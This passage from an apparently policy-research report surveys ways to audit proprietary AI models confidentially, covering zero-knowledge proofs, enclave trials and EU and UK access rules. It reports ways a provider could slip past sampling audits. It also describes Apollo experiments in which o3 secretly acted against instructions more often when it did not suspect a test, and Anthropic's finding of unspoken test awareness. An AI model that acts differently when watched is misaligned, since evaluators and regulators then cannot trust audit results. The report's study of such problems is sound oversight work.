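The faster protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* has a similar problem, because every check discloses a small part of the model. The proof consists of intermediate values along a random path through the network, together with the weights on that path. Committing to a run takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes 12.

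FlashProve-Next works with the ordinary floating-point model, which avoids changing the probabilities. The developer commits to a record of the run and then must prove that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within normal rounding. If half the pieces in a group are bad, the chance that 105 random samples are all good is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A developer that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing. The system checks three groups, so it needs 315 samples.

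At these settings, a provider could still pass after skipping just under half of the computation in a group or replacing just under half of the tokens. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. Sampling is reasonable protection against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but poor protection in a safety audit, where changing one token at the start of a reply can turn an answer into a refusal. Song also lists log-probabilities as out of scope for the first version.

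The proof software can contain mistakes. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and one of its two verifiers. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### IMMACULATE: proving a statistic

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes checking, on a small random sample of requests, how closely a service's logits match those of the advertised model. The aim is to catch a provider that runs something cheaper instead.

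The provider first commits to a high-precision reference version of the model. It then serves customers normally, but keeps a record of the logits for each reply and sends the customer a commitment to that record. The auditor sends requests like any other customer and reveals its identity only after the replies arrive. For those requests, the provider has to run the reference model over the same tokens and prove how far its logits differ from the recorded ones. The auditor receives the distribution of the differences but never sees the logits.

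One measure of the difference is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between two lists of probabilities. If the service gives four words probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and the reference model gives them 0.40, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.09, the gaps add up to 0.08 and the distance is 0.04. Rounding rarely produces a large distance, but a different model often does. The results for LLaMA3-70B were:

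| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised 16-bit model | 0.017% | Under 0.001% (estimate) |
| A version with 8-bit numbers | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |

The lowest detection rate across the study's four models was 1.3%, for an 8-bit version of Qwen3-32B on maths questions. A rate this low is enough if the auditor checks many requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of at least one detection.

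To avoid false accusations, Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three flagged requests a day. The chance of catching the provider on any one day is then at least 30%, so the chance that it escapes for 30 days is at most about 1 in 44,000. The false-alarm rate is less certain because the researchers tested only a few thousand requests, saw no false alarms and estimated the rate by extrapolation.

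Recording the logits slowed the service by only 0.3% to 1.0%. The proof step was 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary inference on GPUs, but it applies to very few requests. For this step, the researchers ran the reference model in an Intel TDX enclave on ordinary processors, although they note that a zero-knowledge proof could do the same job with much more computation. The measured system therefore still depends on trusted hardware in a machine controlled by the provider under audit, so the attacks on TDX described earlier directly threaten it.

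IMMACULATE would be a useful addition to a threshold audit because it helps check whether the public is getting the model that the auditor tested. The auditor looks like an ordinary customer, so the provider can't prepare special replies, as it could for a vetted account. But the test is designed to detect providers that cheat on at least 10% of requests, so a developer that used a different model only for a few sensitive subjects could easily escape notice. The test also doesn't measure how likely a harmful reply is.

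### Releasing only a verdict

None of these tools protects secrets that the output itself reveals, as the secret-sharing example showed. Full lists of logits would still leak the model's last layer.

As with an enclave, the remedy is to release only a pass or a fail against the agreed limit, or a single total for the whole test. When the audit concerns an exact wording, computing this result adds very little work compared with running the model. For free text, the protocol would also have to run the judge, which could add a lot of computation.

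As of early December 2026, no published system appears to do this for a large model. FlashProve hides the weights of a 400-billion-weight model but proves only which token the model picks. Sable includes the probabilities in its calculation but doesn't protect the weights. IMMACULATE releases a statistic instead of the logits, but that statistic measures faithfulness to the advertised model, not harm. ZKAudit allows any agreed function, including a threshold test, but has been used only on much smaller models.

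Even a pass-or-fail answer can reveal a little information, because each verdict narrows the range of possible probabilities. A developer would therefore have to limit how many thresholds an auditor could try on the same reply. Song identifies another leak in systems that sometimes fail to produce a proof for an honest run. Whether they fail depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who collects enough failures can learn about those values. FlashProve-Next is designed to avoid this by tolerating normal rounding errors.

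A zero-knowledge verdict would also expose the prompts to the developer, who has to run the model on them. An auditor willing to use each set of prompts only once might accept that, but one who needs to keep them secret for later audits would still need an enclave, because private inference is too slow for a model of this size.

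## Which designs have been proposed, and what have trials shown?

In 2026 two outside organisations tested a proprietary Google model in an enclave, using prompts that Google could not read. The participants say this was the first trial to protect both a leading company's private model and another organisation's secret test. Earlier trials used public models but still showed how long people take to agree on an audit program, what the hardware can run, and how a user might check that a service runs the audited model.

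### PySyft and mock models

Most trials involving several organisations ran on PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023) compares the approach to the secure data centres that the US government runs for statistics researchers. A researcher with special clearance enters the building without electronic devices, writes analysis code on a computer there and leaves. An employee then reviews the code, runs it and sends the researcher the output.

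PySyft does something similar over the internet. The model's owner puts the real system on a server and publishes a mock version, which accepts the same commands but contains made-up data. The auditor downloads the mock, uses it to write and debug an audit program, and submits the program to the owner. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real system and the auditor downloads the result. For a threshold audit, the mock could return random logits, which would be enough for the auditor to check that the program adds up log-probabilities correctly before it runs on the real model.

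This design lets the auditor write the question and the owner veto it, whereas an ordinary API can answer only the questions its designers planned for. When it runs on the owner's server, it protects only the owner, because the owner can read whatever the auditor sends. OpenMined addresses this by running PySyft in an enclave and giving every party a veto over any use of its own material.

### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

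OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran a trial evaluation using secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test, to their knowledge, of such enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. Neither side risked real secrets, because the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

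Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft server that held its own material and a mock version. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an H100, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. The evaluation then went through four stages:

1. A researcher studied the mock model and mock dataset.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation program and attached rules about its inputs, its outputs and the conditions under which it could run.
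3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's data.
4. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the program, released the result only to the researcher who had started the evaluation, and shut down.

This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing the program and agreeing to it.

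Half an hour is short for an audit, but this program only ran a tiny model on five questions. Both sides sign the exact code, so they have to review it again whenever it changes. At the pilot's pace, an audit that went through 20 versions would need about nine hours of joint calls. Getting internal permission could easily take longer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wanted to measure how long that took each organisation in the pilot, but they published no figure.

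The pilot let the outside researcher see the model's entire architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, which is public, but it would matter a great deal to a company like OpenAI, which asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish even the hidden dimension of its GPT-3.5 models. With larger models, the timing of messages between many GPUs could also reveal details of a developer's system.

Participants also complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, which indicates a secure connection without making people read the certificates.

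OpenMined later reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) that the pilot produced useful feedback on security and ease of use but did not reach the central goal of protecting two organisations' real confidential material.

### Attestable Audits

The 2024 pilot also gave the public no way to know whether the model in the test was the one answering their questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a system that extends from the audit to everyday use. It has three steps, each in its own enclave:

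1. **Prepare.** The developer sends in an encrypted model, and the enclave makes a compressed version that needs less memory. It publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the two versions. Developers can skip this step if the original model fits in the enclave.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the test program and test data. The enclave runs the program and releases a single overall result. A signed statement in a public log ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the data.
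3. **Inference.** When a member of the public uses the service, the enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply.

The third step addresses a weakness of restricted APIs, where a dishonest provider can send the auditor's queries to one model and everyone else's to another. A user who received a harmful reply could also take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. But the developer would have to serve the public from enclaves, a much bigger commitment than using one for a short audit.

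The auditor shares the test program with a regulator but not with the developer, so the developer can't check it for code that steals weights, whereas Anthropic could in the 2024 pilot. The developer relies instead on a sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the enclave, and on a rule that only one overall result can leave. That rule would suit a threshold audit, whose result can be a single pass or fail, but Schnabl and colleagues tested only standard benchmarks.

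The four researchers, all at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology. Amazon both hosted the machine and supplied the hardware protection. The prototype had no GPU and too little memory for a full-size model, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B with each weight compressed to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

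| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Knowledge questions right | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%, but it doubled the cost, mainly because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to get a four-core enclave. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by the prices in their table, that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48.

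At 1.84 tokens a second, one machine would take about 1.6 years to run the earlier sampling audit for a 1-in-1,000 harm, while eight H200s would take about 16 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times normal. GPU enclaves caused much smaller slowdowns in the tests described earlier, so the slow speed is a limit of the prototype rather than the design.

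The benchmark scores show that the system works, but they provide little evidence about safety. A rate of 2.4% is 12 toxic replies out of 500, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 4.2%. All the other toxicity rates in the table fall within that range.

Compression is a more serious problem for a threshold audit. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit the compressed model, serve the original, and use the signed link between them to argue that the audit is a valid approximation. This may be good enough for a broad benchmark score, but it is much less convincing for a harm with a probability of one in a million, because compression changes the model's probabilities and nobody measured how much it changed the small ones. A developer could avoid the problem by using hardware that can hold the original model.

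The design also requires both sides to trust the maker of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each user can choose which signature to trust. But each additional type of enclave gives a thief another way to steal the weights, since breaking any one of them exposes the weights. The researchers also do not resolve the risk that users could extract information about the model through ordinary prompts, which no enclave prevents.

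### Pour Demain's architecture

Attestable Audits gives the auditor one result, but the Brussels think tank Pour Demain wants auditors to see much more of what happens inside a model. Its earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes an architecture in which an enclave holds the model. A component called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives auditors a standard way to study the model's internal computations without revealing the weights. An egress pipeline limits what leaves the enclave, to reduce the risk that someone uses the measurements to reconstruct part of the model.

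McCann-Sayles and Verma, who worked with Pour Demain on the GLM-5.1 test, list four kinds of access that the design allows:

- **Activation capture** records the intermediate values as the model processes a text.
- **Representation steering** changes those values to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- **Expert-routing analysis** shows which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token.
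- **Input gradients** show which parts of a prompt have the most influence on the output.

The list does not include token probabilities, but they should be easy to add because any program that generates text from a language model has to compute them. The four listed items serve a different kind of audit, with which Pour Demain wants to find abilities that a model suppresses during tests, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that training has failed to remove. A threshold audit can easily miss these. If a model gives a harmful reply only after a secret phrase, the probability of that reply will be low for every prompt without the phrase, and the auditor has no reason to try the phrase.

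More access also makes egress control harder. A threshold audit can output just a pass or fail, which is one bit. But an investigator searching for a hidden mechanism may need to examine activations from many prompts before knowing what to look for, which a strict output limit would prevent.

The design includes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently among the parties. This choice is meant to persuade as many developers as possible to take part, since a developer that rejects one arrangement might accept another.

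Pour Demain considers the enclave technology ready for production use, but that is true only where the operator can keep attackers away from the hardware. TEE.fail had already shown in October 2025 that someone with access to the machine could forge attestation reports with cheap equipment. Pour Demain describes the instrumentation as a design that still has to be implemented and tested empirically, and proposes a pilot facility with a limited scope as the next step.

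In June 2026, Pour Demain's GLM-5.1 demonstration tested part of this design on Tinfoil's enclave platform. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it combined vLLM-lens with the access controls from Pour Demain's design. The published results are the timings given earlier and include no findings about the model's safety.

The trial showed that a research tool not designed for enclaves can run inside one on a very large model, though it took about a third longer. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial had no secret weights to protect, and no developer had to approve the auditor's code. It also did not test whether the egress controls would stop an auditor trying to reconstruct the model. Until someone tests that, developers have little reason to accept the promised limit on extraction.

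### Double-blind tests of Gemini

Google announced its trial in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it mainly as a way to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model scores too high because it has already seen the test questions. Trask and colleagues' paper on the trial cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of contamination in about half of the 31 models it examined.

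The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google calls "frontier class" but which is a small, low-cost model from 2025. Two organisations tested it, one after the other:

- **AVERI**, the auditing organisation, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
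- **Singapore's AI Safety Institute** used its own private prompts, designed to provoke content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Google hosted the enclave on its own cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. PySyft managed the exchange. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and according to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

In the general design, only overall scores leave the enclave. In AVERI's test, the model's replies came out in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed each one, so the result didn't depend on an automatic judge inside the enclave. The trial therefore did not test strict control over what leaves the enclave. Google took little risk by releasing the replies, since any customer can get text from the same model.

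The paper describes a method and does not give the number of prompts or the rate of harmful replies, so readers cannot tell from it how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is.

### Approving code that nobody else may read

In the 2024 pilot, both sides could read all the code. That is unrealistic for a commercial model because the program that runs it contains trade secrets. The auditor may also want to hide parts of the test program. Each side then has to approve code that it can't fully read, and that code could send the approving side's secrets out of the enclave.

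Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that a language model's code, even when secret, is largely a series of calls to public software libraries such as PyTorch, for example to add two tables of numbers. The secret is which operations the developer uses and in what order. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor doesn't learn how the model works but knows that its hidden code can't leak the prompts. The same check can protect the weights from hidden parts of the auditor's program.

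Either side can set up and pay for the enclave. The only extra power this gives them is to turn it off. Both sides then check the attestation report, upload their files and review each other's partly hidden code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and they agree in advance who will receive the result.

The Gemini trial did not fully apply this method. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary operations that are not in any public library, and the team decided replacing them would take too much engineering work. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it all against the agreed list.

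Trask and colleagues also admit that outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's builds and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. But outsiders have validated the process that builds the enclave's operating system, whose source code is public.

These limits matter most to an evaluator who suspects the developer might cheat, because the trial gave evaluators no fully independent way to check on Google. It still protected the prompts well against accidental leaks.

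The paper also doesn't describe a check that the weights in the enclave were the ones used in Google's public service. Attestable Audits covers this in its third step, and a similar step would have made the Gemini results more useful to the public. The attestation supports a claim about the software in one enclave, but most people use Gemini through a service the trial did not examine.

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might one day help test very capable models on tasks such as hacking. They argue that if such a model altered its weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. However, they also say that the enclave takes each fingerprint when it loads the software, so it would not detect a later change unless something measured the software again.

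### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues conclude that the time people need for legal agreements and code review has replaced computing as the main obstacle to this kind of audit. They put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure that comes from NVIDIA and was not measured in the trial.

The conclusion is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. The trial's paper gives no figures for the hours that lawyers, engineers and reviewers spent. The evidence comes from the 2024 pilot, where 27 of the 28 minutes were human work. That test was very small, and the computers would run for much longer with a large model and thousands of prompts. The 27 minutes also left out the legal work, which was presumably far greater for Google's real model than for GPT-2.

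A threshold audit is easier to approve in advance than an exploratory one. It needs one program that calculates probabilities and compares them with a limit, and the parties can approve it once and run it on as many prompts as they like. In an exploratory audit, each finding suggests a new test. A developer that releases a new model every few months could save time by reusing the approved program, although the auditor would still have to check the new model's code.

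Trask and colleagues hope that standard attestation procedures will eventually remove almost all of the human work. Such procedures could replace much of the checking of software versions and keys, but people would still have to negotiate what an auditor may ask and who may publish the result.

The team's next technical goal is to run the method on clusters of machines, because the Gemini trial used a single GPU and leading models need far more. The team also wants to hide the model's architecture more completely. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had already listed both goals as future work in the 2024 pilot.

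### Has an outside auditor received token probabilities?

| Trial | Model | Host | Real secrets | What the auditor received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 (public) | Microsoft's cloud | None | The result of an approved program |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B (public) | Amazon's cloud | None | One overall score per benchmark |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 (public) | Tinfoil's platform | None | Access to activations |
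| AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (proprietary) | Google's cloud | Weights and prompts | Text replies |

As of early December 2026, no published trial has given an outside auditor token probabilities from a proprietary frontier model. The Gemini trial is the only one in the table with a proprietary model, and its evaluators worked from the text of the replies. The GLM-5.1 demonstration gave much deeper access, but to a model that anyone can download.

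Unpublished audits may have gone further. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as audits of token-level probabilities. They name no cases, and they say this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

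## Who is asking for deeper access, and what do the rules require?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, lists logits among the things external evaluators should receive "as appropriate". The European Commission can also demand deep access, including to the weights, for its own tests, but the rules for this don't mention logits. In the United States and the United Kingdom, outside testing before release has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. Several research and auditing groups want deeper access, while developers and security specialists want firm limits on it, but neither side has said much about token probabilities in particular.

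### What the European Commission can demand

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission's AI Office can test a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the developer has not supplied enough information to tell. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

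The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force eight days later. The Commission may ask for:

- access through an API, or the internal access that the developer's own employees have
- the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

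Neither text mentions logits or log-probabilities, but the Commission could get them. Anyone with the weights can compute logits, and the Commission could ask for them explicitly in a request for API access, because each request has to specify the technical means and components involved. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service, which would prevent a developer from blocking a sampling audit with a low daily limit. Developers may not impose constraints "that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". An API that hid token probabilities from a probability-threshold audit would arguably break this rule.

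The regulation also protects the tests by letting the Commission order a developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. This addresses part of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne described in 2025. But the order is not a technical safeguard, so evaluators with only API access would have to trust the developer to obey it.

When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and have security procedures. A private auditor whom the Commission has not appointed can't use these powers.

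### What the Code of Practice promises

Private auditors have more to gain from the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

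Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test these models. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, teams that test a model should get "adequate access" to it and, where "appropriate", to its activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". The list does not name log-probabilities, but they almost certainly count as raw outputs. The teams should also get enough computing power to repeat their tests and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

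Readers of the Code disagree about whether this list applies to external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes logits in the access they should receive. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the same list as the access that in-house evaluators should receive. The wording favours applying the list to external evaluators, because Appendix 3.5 provides for them to have adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4".

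Even so, "as appropriate" gives developers a lot of discretion. The chapter has no test for when logits are appropriate, and it tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. A developer could reasonably withhold logits from a team that only tests whether people can get dangerous advice from a chatbot, but it would be harder to justify withholding them from an audit that has to calculate the probability of an exact reply.

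The Code also requires external evaluators to agree to protect confidential commercial information if they need to see it. Developers may not store or analyse a test's inputs and outputs "without express permission from the evaluators". A separate appendix requires developers to protect unreleased weights while they are in use, with attested enclaves where appropriate. It presents enclaves as a defence against theft, not as a way to give evaluators more access.

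### The United States and the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The institute had no power to compel developers. In a statement published with the EU Code, the chairs of the safety chapter said the institute had no regulation to enforce. In September 2025 the UK government acknowledged in a policy paper that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", partly because companies worry about security and commercial secrets.

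The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government gave it a stronger focus on national security, including the risk of backdoors in models from rival countries.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) still describes outside access as voluntary. It lists California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act among the laws whose aims unreliable tests could undermine. It doesn't cite any of them as granting a right to logits, which it mentions only in connection with the EU Code. Apollo suggests that the US government could include deeper access in its evaluation standards for buying AI for high-stakes work. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate even without a general legal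 duty.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Charnock and colleagues describe one, AEF-1, which calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. For a threshold audit, that should mean access to token probabilities, but evaluators can't force developers to follow the standard.

### What evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues reviewed public reports of external evaluations up to January 2026. Most evaluators could only send prompts and read replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning. They often had little time. The UK institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code suggests at least 20 business days.

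| Evaluator | Publicly known access beyond ordinary prompts and replies |
|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Several versions of the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic use to block harmful requests, with details of their design, known weaknesses and scores |
| METR, which tests what models can do on their own | OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results |
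| Apollo Research | Experiments with OpenAI that involved editing the reasoning of its o3 model |

None of these accounts mentions token probabilities. The filter scores that the government institutes received show how a separate program rated a text, not how likely the language model was to write it. Charnock and colleagues also found no case of outside evaluators having full white-box access to a closed model. They say they relied on public information, so some evaluators may have received more access.

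### The case for deeper access

The EU Code doesn't define how much access is enough, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities and match each level to a standard in the Code.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, the option to turn filters off | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
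| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | Large gains in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full logits, activations and gradients, and more flexible fine-tuning | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces two kinds of error: missing a dangerous ability and overstating one. Log-probabilities let evaluators calculate some results directly instead of estimating them from repeated samples, which could partly make up for a short testing period. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing safeguards can deal with most of the remaining risk.

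AL2 may not be enough for a threshold audit. It includes the log-probabilities of "output tokens", which could mean only the tokens the model picks, and a threshold audit also needs values for tokens the model might never pick. Only AL3 provides full logits, but a complete list of log-probabilities would work just as well. An agreement that promises "AL2 access" should therefore state how many tokens the log-probabilities will cover.

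The definitions of these labels have already started to change. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but put logits in AL2 and move the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2.

The claim that AL2 is already state of the art has also weakened. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI source to show that companies have offered log-probabilities before, but OpenAI has since stopped providing them for its most capable public models.

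*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, recommends a broader audit that covers the whole company, because harm can also come from weak security, poor decisions or a model the company uses only internally. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals, records of training and computing, and documents about how the company makes decisions. The amount of access would depend on how much certainty the audit is meant to provide.

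*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all leading developers. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper considers the top two levels impossible for now. A threshold audit would be only one piece of evidence in such a scheme. Its result would expire when the company changed the model, since the paper argues that a finding should lapse once its assumptions no longer hold.

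Apollo Research wants white-box access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In experiments with OpenAI, researchers measured how often o3 secretly acted against its instructions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in 0.8%. Apollo therefore asks for access to activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safety measures. If a developer has a way to suppress test awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have it too.

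Apollo does not list logits among its demands, and they would not solve the problem of models recognising tests. If a model is ten times less likely to give a harmful reply when it recognises a test, an auditor with logits will measure that lower probability very precisely but still underestimate the probability in ordinary use. This is a serious weakness for threshold audits, because their test prompts often look nothing like normal conversation.

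These groups overlap. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the proposal by Charnock and colleagues. Two Apollo researchers contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Apollo wrote its article with AVERI. Apollo and AVERI also carry out evaluations, so they would benefit from better access. None of this undermines the experimental results, but it makes agreement among these papers weak evidence of a wider consensus.

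### The case for limits

Hurel and colleagues set out the security risks in most detail. They consulted 39 experts, including staff at leading AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The report rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. Its ratings for access to the model itself include:

| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model's abilities | Bypassing safety measures | Accidental exposure |
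|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and receiving text, reasoning or logits | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the weights or safety controls | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |

The main theft risk from queries is distillation. The report rates text and logits together in one row, so it doesn't show how much risk logits add for an evaluator who already receives text. The experiment by Nie and colleagues described earlier suggests that the added risk can be small, at least for a narrow skill when the full solutions are visible.

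Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real examples tend not to involve auditors with access to logits. In one example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a good reason not to hand out weights, and logit-level access avoids doing so. In another, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models through large numbers of automated queries, which a customer could send from an ordinary account.

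The report makes a stronger case for caution about everyday security. An attacker could steal an evaluator's password, or an account could stay open after the audit ends. Either would give an outsider whatever access the evaluator had, and logits would make a stolen account more valuable. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers match the safeguards to the risk rather than refuse access, using accounts that expire automatically, security checks on evaluators, and APIs that offer only what the agreed test requires.

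The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is more reserved. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside tests can add expertise and confidence but can't replace a company's own. It recommends that evaluators receive "only the minimum information necessary" and prove they can protect sensitive information before they get it. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some internal tests without seeing company secrets. The report leaves developers much of the decision about when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

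The minimum-information principle can be consistent with releasing logits. If an audit checks whether the probability of an exact wording is below a very low limit, token probabilities are the minimum information the auditor needs. The same principle would support releasing only a pass or fail result instead of the logits, if the auditor can trust the program that produces it. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't discuss either case.

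Industry objections went further while the EU was drafting its Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that external testing should be voluntary for three reasons:

- The AI Act allows developers to choose between internal and external testing.
- Few outsiders are qualified to assess the most serious risks.
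- The science of evaluation is too young to show which external tests are valid, so compulsory testing could waste limited resources.

The paper also objects to the draft's emphasis on grey-box and white-box access and prefers more flexible methods, such as letting outsiders contribute to internal tests or paying people who report flaws. It asks the drafters to remove some documentation requirements that could reveal trade secrets, including details of unusual model designs and how companies make artificial training data.

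The final Code kept external testing and named logits, but it partly met these objections. Developers don't need an external evaluator if they can't find a qualified one, and they have to provide deeper access only "as appropriate".

### What each side answers

Supporters of deeper access accept that it carries risks, including leaks through log-probabilities. To address these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and using confidentiality agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. It also suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices.

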